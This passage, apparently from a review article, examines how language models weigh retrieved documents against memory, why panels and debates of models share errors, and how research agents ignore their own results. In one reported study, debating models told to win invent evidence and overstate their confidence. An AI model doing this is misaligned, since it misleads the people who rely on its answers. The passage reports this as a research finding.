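| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: ConFiQA | Llama 3.1 8B: SQuAD | Qwen3-8B: ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B: SQuAD |
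|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt only | 49.0 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| Decoding: fixed α | 38.1 | 41.8 | 62.0 | 44.5 |
| Decoding: AdaCAD | 48.1 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| Decoding: COIECD | 60.1 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 55.2 |
| Training: Context-DPO | 76.7 | 45.8 | 63.9 | 44.9 |
| Training: ParamMute | 73.2 | 48.5 | 83.7 | 52.1 |
| Training: CANOE | 77.7 | 49.7 | 86.5 | 53.4 |

Training appears much more effective than decoding methods on ConFiQA, a set of questions with altered documents, but all the trained methods learned from other ConFiQA questions and the decoding methods did not. On SQuAD, which also contained altered facts but was not used in training, the best decoding method outperformed the best trained one for both models. On FaithEval, whose conflicts involve reasoning, the trained methods led by 9 percentage points for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Context-DPO had almost no effect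 on Qwen3-8B even on ConFiQA, so the training itself may have failed.

The comparison tested the methods on the same data but didn't prepare them equally. A fairer one would train models and tune the decoding methods on one source of conflicts, then test them all on others. The results closest to such a test, on SQuAD and FaithEval, disagree. Large gains also don't always require training. KRE, a prompting method, scored 74.7% on ConFiQA with Llama, only 3 points below the best trained method in the table.

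Gao and colleagues' method combines the two approaches. A probe reads the model's activations to find statements that conflict with the model's memory, the system marks those statements in the prompt, and the developers fine-tune the model to pay more attention to marked text. The method scored 91.7% on ConFiQA with Llama, compared with 48.1% for AdaCAD. But when Yu and colleagues tested it under the name CLEAR, LLaMA3-8B followed altered documents slightly less often with it than with AdaCAD on all three question sets. The two teams' results also conflict on decoding with a fixed α, which raised faithfulness by 11 percentage points in the FIDES test on Natural Questions and lowered it by 11 in Gao and colleagues' test on ConFiQA. The models, prompts and questions differed, and each team's method did best in its own test, so independent comparisons would be more informative than either team's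 results.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compare the approaches in *Seeing through the Conflict*, but their comparison is hard to use. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained small components that give it signals about whether a document is relevant, whether the document's facts agree with the question, and whether the model could answer unaided. They tested this system against a decoding method and a model fine-tuned on altered and irrelevant documents. By their measure of how often a good document filled a gap in the model's knowledge, their system scored 69.2% on one set, the decoding method 51.3%, and the fine-tuned model 43.7%.

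In their summary, Ye and colleagues report that their system cuts the rate at which misleading documents override the model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points, but their table contradicts this. The table, in which lower is supposed to be better, gives 19.5% for ordinary prompting and 61.9% for their system, which would be a large increase. A rate of 19.5% also can't fall by 29.3 points. The column may instead show how often models resisted misleading documents, but then the improvement would be 42.4 points, not 29.3. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study can't show which approach handles misleading documents better.

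### When the document is wrong

When users ask about a document itself, they want the model to follow it. For example, a user who asks about a contract's late-payment terms wants those terms, however unusual they are. But when a user asks whether a test is legally required, they want the truth, and the document is only evidence of it.

How far that evidence should count depends on how reliable the document and the memory are. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's memory is right with probability p, the document is right with probability d, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree:

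chance that the document is right = d(1 − p) ÷ [d(1 − p) + p(1 − d)]

If a model's memory is right 80% of the time and disagrees with a document from an official source that is right 95% of the time, the document's answer has an 83% chance of being right. If the document comes from a forum that is right 60% of the time, the chance is 27%, and the model should keep its own answer. A miscalibrated model that put its own reliability at 99% would give the official source's answer only a 16% chance and reject it.

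Context-aware decoding has no term for the reliability of the source, so it amplifies a document's effect whether the text came from a regulator or a forum. Training on altered documents has the same gap if the correct reply is always the document's answer, because the training data then include no examples in which the model should reject that answer.

Jin and colleagues tested both obedience and scepticism in five open models. They used three question sets with sound documents and three with misleading ones, and varied the instruction. The strict instruction required the models to answer from the document. The truth-seeking instruction warned them that the document might mislead and asked for the factually correct answer.

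The warning had little effect. On the misleading sets, 57.9% of answers repeated the document's false claim, and only 25.8% were right. Qwen2.5-14B answered 92.8% of the questions in one of these sets correctly with no document and 36.0% with a misleading one. But the models could also rely on documents too little. Under the strict instruction, they gave the document's answer almost every time on that set, but only 50% to 63% of the time on NQ-Swap, a set whose passages contain substituted answers. One model can therefore rely on documents too much in one setting and too little in another, so a correction that always increases or always decreases this reliance can't fix both.

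Jin and colleagues' method, Intent-Guided Decoding, can push either way. It runs the model with the user's prompt, with an instruction to follow the document, and with no document, and then combines the results:

final probability ∝ probability under the user's prompt × (probability following the document ÷ probability from memory)^λ

A positive λ favours the document and a negative λ favours memory. In the simulant D2 example, if the model responds to the document the same way under both prompts, λ = 1 gives "optional" a probability of 0.12, the same as context-aware decoding. With λ = −1, that probability rises to 0.95. The sign of λ depends on the user's instruction and on how concentrated each set of probabilities is. When the model gives consistent answers without the document and strongly prefers them, the system can skip this step and use the remembered answer.

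These are the average percentages of correct answers under the truth-seeking instruction, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Sound documents: none → in prompt → with the method | Misleading documents: none → in prompt → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 → 85 → 82 | 70 → 17 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45 → 86 → 81 | 82 → 30 → 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45 → 84 → 80 | 67 → 36 → 59 |
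| Mistral-7B | 43 → 72 → 69 | 60 → 13 → 43 |
| Phi-4 14B | 42 → 81 → 77 | 61 → 33 → 57 |

Supplying documents makes models much more accurate when the documents are sound and much less accurate when they are misleading. One method recovers most of the lost accuracy for four of the models, but lowers accuracy with sound documents by 2 to 5 percentage points. Comparing the model's confidence in two complete answers and picking one was a cruder approach. With one such rule, Qwen3-32B got 64% right with misleading documents but only 60% with sound ones.

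The method's gains outweigh its losses only when enough documents are misleading. If the two groups of questions are otherwise alike, the threshold is about 5% of documents for Qwen3-32B and about 15% for Llama-3-8B. A company that searches the open web might need the method, but one that searches only its own current manuals might do better without it.

The test also favours memory, because the researchers treated the original answer as true and the altered one as false. A document may contradict the model because the facts have changed or because the model learned an error. A model that consistently remembers the uncorrected clause on simulant D2 would meet the method's standard for reliable memory, so the method could replace a correct answer from the official text with the old mistake. Ye and colleagues report a related pattern, in which their models switched to the document's answer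 in about 42% of cases when their estimated ability to answer unaided was low, but in only 4% when it was high. This protects correct answers when the model's confidence is justified, but it also leaves confident errors uncorrected.

A better test would include some questions that the model answers correctly from memory and some that it gets wrong, and would pair each with both a true and a false document from sources of known reliability. A model couldn't pass by always following the document or always trusting its memory, because each would sometimes be wrong. Developers could also train models on data built the same way. Faithfulness-QA already contains a true and a false version of each passage, but it doesn't indicate which source is more reliable, so a model could learn to reject false passages only by relying on its memory or on clues in the text.

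### Legal research tools

Law is a demanding test of deployed retrieval systems because its sources are authoritative but go out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval, on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on about 43%.

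Access to a professional database did not prevent errors, but these rates don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the commercial tools may have used different underlying models and instructions. A tool can also have a low error rate and still give unhelpful answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI answered about 65% accurately. The products have changed since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to their current error rates.

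One of the errors shows that an answer can follow a real document and still be wrong. When asked what standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A decoding method that pushed the model towards the text of *Casey* would have made this error more likely. A scaffold could have caught it by checking whether a later decision had overruled the case. Legal databases already support this check, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

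## Whether models can catch each other's errors

Few fields have a database that records which sources are no longer valid. In other fields, the only checker practical to run on every answer is often a language model, either a different one or the one that wrote the answer. Developers arrange such checks in four main ways. In self-review, a model receives its own answer, looks for mistakes and writes a new version. In voting, several models, or several copies of one, answer separately, and a program takes the most common answer. In debate, the models also answer separately, but each then reads the others' answers and arguments and answers again. After a few rounds, a program counts the votes or a judge model decides. In auditing, one model proposes an answer with its evidence, and a second model, which had no part in writing the answer, judges whether the evidence supports it.

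Self-review has the weakest record of the four arrangements. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback tended to make them worse, changing right answers to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. A model usually repeats a mistake it has learned well. Another model might not share that mistake, so the value of the other three arrangements depends on how often models share mistakes.

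### Correlated errors and effective votes

Suppose five models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one model alone. Real panels fall somewhere between, and the number of effective votes measures where:

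effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n is the number of models, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as having fewer votes. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 ÷ ρ but never exceeds it.

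*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven developers. On two sets of questions, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, they chose the better of two explanations. The average correlation on the first set was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, a majority vote of five models that are each right 70% of the time would be right only about 73% of the time at that correlation, compared with 84% if their errors were independent.

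| Question set | Effective votes, of 9 | Majority of the panel | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the figure in the last column, even with access to the correct answers. Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none of them would have been wrong.

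The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so someone without labelled questions couldn't have known which to choose. On MNLI, the average judge was right on 67.5% of the questions, and the panel beat that by 4.5 percentage points. Each "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the questions came from those that divided people most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

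Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, because two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. To the extent that more accurate models do share more errors, voting will help less as models improve.

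Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. Stronger models lost marks wherever they were right and the grader was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% isn't good evidence that the group has the knowledge and only needs a better way to combine it.

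### Debate and the loss of disagreement

Models in a debate can lose their initial independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, for each of three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the control condition, called reflection, each copy went through the same number of rounds but saw only its own earlier answers. Comparing debate with reflection therefore separates the effect of reading the other copies' messages from the effect of extra thinking.

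| Model | Accuracy: debate minus first-round vote | Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Debate took twelve replies per question and the first-round vote took three, so the small gains in accuracy required four times as many replies. Reflection also took twelve, and debate was not clearly more accurate than reflection for Qwen or Gemma. Debate was clearly more accurate for Llama, but only because reflection had made Llama less accurate.

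On questions where the copies disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. When a two-to-one split became unanimous in the three-round debates, the group settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted models that had just read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. Among Qwen's answers that changed during debate, 65% had already switched to the final choice at that point, compared with 22% in reflection. A model may therefore decide before it writes the argument for its new answer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the argument explains the change. The messages still mattered, and the reasoning in them had more influence than the bare answers. The description of the sender also mattered. All three models gave more weight to a stated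 track record than to a professional title, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a sender with no description.

Disagreement between models is useful because it shows which answers to check. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether short programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all seven judges agreed on each of those 22.

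Shu then added an outside check that ran each program on a fifth of its test cases. The check replaced one judge's vote, so it could change the outcome only where the judges had split four to three. Shu tried replacing each judge in turn on each program, for a total of 2,037 replacements per round. The check changed the majority's verdict in eight of these before the debate, each time for the better, and in none after one or more rounds of debate.

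Those eight cases come from only two programs. The test also left out most of the programs where the check could have mattered. More than half of the original 600 programs dropped out because a judge's reply was unreadable. Before the debate, the judges had split four to three on 28.5% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.4% of those that remained.

Much of the convergence didn't require a debate. Having the judges take a second look without seeing any other verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them the others' verdicts without the reasoning brought this to 92%. When Shu showed them random verdicts instead, about 90% of the changes went towards the random majority. Many of the judges who changed their minds were presumably correcting a mistake, since the majority was right about most of these programs, but the remaining errors no longer show up as disagreements.

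Batra and colleagues' models stayed more independent when they reflected alone. Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, which may have made it easier for them to converge. In both studies, the votes were most informative at the start, so a developer who wants an outside check should run it before the judges reconsider or see each other's verdicts.

### Comparisons at equal computation

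A debate that takes twelve replies should be compared with other ways of using the same number of replies. But according to Pavlíček and colleagues, researchers usually compare systems with several roles only against one call to the same model. Jerge and Evans found that studies of methods that leave the model unchanged used many different benchmarks and models. They then tested six such methods, including step-by-step reasoning, voting over repeated samples, and debate. All six helped on average with maths word problems and with merging documents. But Jerge and Evans report that each method lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark, so a developer could make almost any of them look good or bad by choosing the test.

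Pavlíček and colleagues summarise studies that compared methods on equal budgets. With an equal number of replies, debate did not beat voting over repeated samples. With an equal limit on reasoning tokens, a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that need several facts, and the designs became competitive only when the supplied text was heavily corrupted. In another study, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting at equal computation, a difference within the margin of error. In the same study, no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as one reply from the 70-billion-parameter version.

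Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment compares a larger model, repeated voting and a procedure with several roles. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with the fact-checkers' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims, and no system could search for more. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". The procedure with several roles, which they call a Tribunal, works as follows:

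1. An advocate and a challenger, working separately, propose findings for or against the claim, with quotations from the passages.
2. Code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the quotations, without knowing who proposed them or what they were meant to show, and judges whether they support or contradict the claim.
4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes a set of fixed rules.
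5. Code derives the verdict. If all the admitted findings point one way, the claim is supported or refuted. If they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict, the evidence is conflicting. If no finding is admitted, the Tribunal abstains.

The main results, with 9B and 27B standing for versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, were:

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Firm verdicts (share right) | Tokens per claim |
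|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 (75%) | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 146 (81%) | 3,824 |
| Vote over five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 (77%) | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 (78%) | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, corrected by the 9B Tribunal | 195 | not given | about 21,000 |

A firm verdict here is any verdict except "not enough information". Five other versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right.

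The Tribunal's low total comes mainly from abstaining. The researchers counted an abstention as "not enough information", which was the right verdict for only 45 of the 300 claims. The 9B Tribunal abstained on 132 claims and got credit for 34 of them, while the single judge was right on 63 of the same 132. The Tribunal also almost never returned "conflicting evidence", which was the right verdict for another 45. When it reached a firm verdict, it was right slightly more often than the judge.

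Letting the judge's verdict stand whenever the Tribunal abstained removed this loss. The Tribunal then corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes and overturned 7 of its right verdicts, which brought the number of right verdicts to 195. Asking the same model five times and taking a vote reached 196 with slightly fewer tokens, so the extra roles improved accuracy no more than repetition did. Both gains are small, and the Tribunal's could be due to chance. The vote differs from the single judge only in the order of the passages and the number of readings, but on 8% of claims it changed whether the verdict was right.

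The 27B judge also lost points by answering "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the incident and the sentences but didn't give the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, but the 27B judge did not. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it more closely. The result doesn't show that larger models are worse at checking facts in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt using the 9B model and switched off reasoning for every model.

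The checks run by code also made mistakes. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the figures in the evidence were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges refuted the claim, while every version of the Tribunal abstained. In at least one version, the auditor had agreed that the figures contradicted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not specify a period.

Code also let bad findings through. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the 9B Tribunal still gave firm verdicts on 38 claims, almost as many as the judge's 43. It ruled that the evidence refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The code could confirm only that the quotation was real, and the auditor didn't notice that the passage was about something else.

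### When checking works

Checking is most likely to help when it brings in information the first model lacked. A survey of self-correction cited by Pavlíček and colleagues finds that models can improve their answers when they get reliable outside feedback. Shu's test cases provided such feedback, and looking up whether a court has overruled a case would too. In the experiment on 300 claims, every system read the same passages, so the extra roles could add only judgment.

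Checking also works better on tasks where it is easier than finding the answer, and Aksu's scaffold relies on this asymmetry. A language model usually can't exploit it fully, because judging an answer takes some of the ability needed to produce it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment with fifteen models in which the checker's accuracy rose with its own ability to solve the problem. Mistakes by stronger models were also much harder to detect. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate between strong models helped a weaker judge on code and logic problems when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

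Using models that make different mistakes should help as well. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. They calculated that if a judge always sided with whichever model was right, a pair would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. The reduction was larger for models from different companies. But each question had only two possible answers, which inflates these figures. Even if both models guessed at random, a perfect judge would halve their mistakes.

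Chen and colleagues also found that results depended on the models' instructions. Models told to win an argument invented evidence and overstated their confidence. For four of the six pairs, this reduced the detection score by 14 to 45 points compared with the better model alone, on a measure that emphasises finding every error. Models that sought consensus scored close to the pair's average, because the stronger model gave up correct judgments. The best results came from asking the models to supply missing evidence and concede good points, while code checked their quotations. On average, this beat both the better model alone and repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues developed this method themselves and tested it mainly on one benchmark, so it needs independent confirmation.

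Models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the Tribunal's 27B Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B, and its errors overlapped with the 27B judge's at least as much as before. When each model judged claims alone, they were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. In many of these cases, both probably declined to decide, since each gave a firm verdict on only about half of the claims.

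The 27B judge gained most from a Tribunal whose auditor was the 9B model, which is from the same family but made decisions much more readily. The 27B judge's total rose from 156 to 186, equal to the 9B judge's total alone. A developer choosing a checker should therefore test the candidates on a few hundred labelled questions and compare their mistakes, instead of relying on who made each model.

### Training the judge of a debate

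In one debate system, the model that gave the verdicts was the weak point, as we would expect from the regress argument for training. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the system, DebateCV, to help models weigh conflicting evidence. An earlier single-model system had used a 2008 figure to reject the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, although it had also retrieved a newer source that confirmed it. In DebateCV, one model argues for a claim and another against it, using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator model summarises the arguments and either continues the debate or gives a verdict.

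Without further training, the moderator often labeled decisive evidence as insufficient or conflicting, and it made more mistakes in longer debates. He and colleagues suggest that it avoided verdicts that would contradict either debater.

They corrected this by training the moderator on debates about 3,068 claims with known verdicts. First they fine-tuned it on 2,148 debates that ended in the right verdict. For the other 920, another model wrote a justification for the right verdict, and they trained the moderator to prefer that to its original response. They then tested it on 500 new claims from AVeriTeC, with Llama 3.1 8B giving the verdict in every system:

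| System | Right, with retrieved evidence | Right, with no evidence | False "not enough evidence" | False "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, prompted | 45.6% | 25.8% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 53.4% | 46.0% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 72.0% | 65.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Single model, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 57.6% | not given | not given |

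Training nearly eliminated the false neutral verdicts and raised accuracy with retrieved evidence by 18.6 percentage points. A single model fine-tuned to give verdicts did almost as well without debate, so training accounts for most of the improvement. The debate still added 1.8 points, but He and colleagues estimate that it costs about 3.4 times as much as a single prompted call.

The moderator may also have learned which verdicts are common. It judged 65% of the claims correctly without any evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues report that about three in five AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so a model that always answered "refuted" would score nearly as well. A moderator that had stopped giving neutral verdicts would also have a very low rate of false neutral verdicts. To test whether the trained moderator learned to weigh evidence or only to avoid neutral verdicts, researchers could remove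 the relevant evidence from each claim, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, and count how often it still gives a firm verdict.

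## Why research agents ignore their own findings

A fact-checking system weighs a fixed set of passages and gives one verdict. A research agent also has to choose its own tests, interpret each result and decide whether to keep its working theory. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) argues that current agents do this badly. It attributes the failures to the underlying model and concludes that scaffolding alone can't fix them.

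The study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In four of these, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, training a program to predict the properties of materials, or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to infer the structure of a compound, the metal ions in a solution or the wiring of a resistor network. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. GPT-4o, the oldest, dates from 2024, and none of the three is a leading model now.

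### Turning a run into a graph

To study how agents reason as well as whether they succeed, Ríos-García and colleagues converted the written record of each run, called a trace, into a graph. In a first pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled parts of each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the labelled parts. An arrow can show that a hypothesis led to a test, that evidence informed or contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaced another. A program then searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

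In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. The main part of the graph runs as follows:

1. Hypothesis: the compound is the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid.
2. Test: the agent simulates the ester's proton NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it.
3. Evidence: the simulated spectrum has a signal from six hydrogens where the real one has a signal from three.
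4. Judgment: the agent writes "So this isn't isopropyl ester", and an arrow marks this as contradicting the hypothesis.
5. Commitment: the agent puts the mismatch down to errors in the simulation and submits the isopropyl ester as its answer.

No arrow leads from the hypothesis to a replacement, so the program records a contradiction without repair.

Evidence non-uptake means obtaining a result and carrying on without using it. In the graph, this is a piece of evidence with no arrow to any later judgment or hypothesis. In another run, the agent requested a list of molecules with the formula C18H14O2 and received 20, including the correct one. It said that it was looking at the list, then simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which could not have been on the list because its formula is C16H12O2.

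The main results were:

| Pattern found in the run | All runs analysed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

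The figures for individual models come from a table in the appendix. The text beside it gives very different figures, with Claude revising after refutation in only 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 1%. The table fits the overall results much better, so the text may describe an earlier version of the analysis.

### What the 68% measures

The headline figure is the share of runs in which at least one result went unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that overlooked only 5% of its results would still overlook at least one in 64% of runs with 20 results (1 − 0.95²⁰).

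Some of those results also didn't matter. The annotating model was instructed to count every tool output as evidence, even a list of the files in a folder. This may explain why non-uptake was most common in the routine workflows, at 82%, and least common in the tasks that required hypotheses, at 60%. It may also explain why Claude, the most successful model, did so much worse on this measure than GPT-OSS, since Claude made more tool calls and so had more results to leave unused.

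Missing arrows can also make a result look ignored when the agent used it. The annotating model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was uncertain about. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the annotations in a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that the model had produced, which wouldn't show how many it had missed.

The 26% figure for revision has a different weakness, because it includes runs in which the agent's first hypothesis was correct and nothing needed revising. A better measure would count only the runs in which a result contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The closest published figure is the share of runs with an unrepaired contradiction, which was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS. The isopropyl ester case shows that an agent can blatantly keep a belief that its evidence should have overturned, but these rates don't measure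 how often that happens.

In Ríos-García and colleagues' table, revision was about three times as common in Claude's runs as in GPT-OSS's, which seems to conflict with their claim that the structure of reasoning is similar across models. This difference somewhat supports the view that the underlying model matters, but the three models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training was responsible.

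### How much the scaffold mattered

The claim that scaffolding can't repair these failures depends largely on a comparison of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and next action as tagged text, while in structured tool calling it sends each action through a dedicated interface. Both scaffolds then run the tool, add the result to the conversation and repeat, so they differ mainly in how the model writes its actions. Neither makes the agent test a hypothesis before answering or revise one when evidence contradicts it.

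Ríos-García and colleagues made graphs only of ReAct runs, so the graphs can't show whether even these two scaffolds lead to different reasoning. Experts did label 773 traces from both scaffolds by hand, using a separate list of good and bad behaviours. For most of these behaviours, the differences between models were larger than those between scaffolds. But some differences between scaffolds were large. Claude stated a plan 240 times in its ReAct traces and 34 times in its tool-calling traces.

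The best-known figures from the study are 41.4% of explained variance for the underlying model and 1.5% for the scaffold. They come from a calculation in two stages. The first estimates each model's ability in each domain from a set of questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The second stage predicts whether an agent will succeed at its task:

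log odds of success = baseline + effects of ability + setting + task + scaffold + detail of the tool descriptions

A setting is a domain at one level of difficulty. The 41.4% is the share for reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from 20 to 25 questions per domain. Those questions test whether a model can answer questions about, say, circuits or spectra. They don't test whether it tends to use a result it has just obtained, which is what the graphs are about, so a model could score well on them and still submit the isopropyl ester.

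Shares of variance also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose, and comparing very unequal models in two similar scaffolds almost guarantees a small share for the scaffold. Suppose three models shift the log odds of success by −2, 0 and +2, and two scaffolds shift them by −0.25 and +0.25. The variance is 2.67 for the models and 0.06 for the scaffolds, so the scaffolds account for about 2% of the combined variance. If the models had shifted the log odds by only −0.25, 0 and +0.25, the same scaffolds would account for 60%.

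The calculation hides one large effect. None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues considered lets the effect of a scaffold depend on the underlying model, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can appear to do very little. These are the average success rates implied by their published scores, with each setting counted equally:

| Model | All 17 settings: ReAct → tool calling | Six hypothesis-driven settings: ReAct → tool calling |
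|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% → 49% | 48% → 37% |
| GPT-4o | 22% → 20% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% → 32% | 8% → 14% |

GPT-OSS did far worse than GPT-4o when both used ReAct, but better when both used tool calling. Changing the scaffold raised its score on building catalyst surfaces from 0% to 100%. Much of this improvement probably came from better formatting, since 41% of its traces contained malformed output, such as missing tags. Preventing formatting errors doesn't improve a model's reasoning.

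Claude's results are more relevant because malformed output affected only 0.5% of its traces. It did 11 percentage points better on hypothesis-driven tasks with ReAct, the scaffold that has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. This difference is suggestive but imprecise, because some settings contained few tasks.

Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits near the end of their appendix. They say that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, and that they tested no hierarchical planners, teams of agents or separate planning stages. Yet in their abstract they conclude that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that switching between two simple scaffolds didn't repair them.

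### Giving an agent part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested what they call an extreme form of scaffolding. They started new attempts at a task by replaying part of an earlier successful run, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The system executed every replayed tool call again, so the agent could continue from the same point. They did the same with failed runs, and made 15 attempts in each condition. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time without help.

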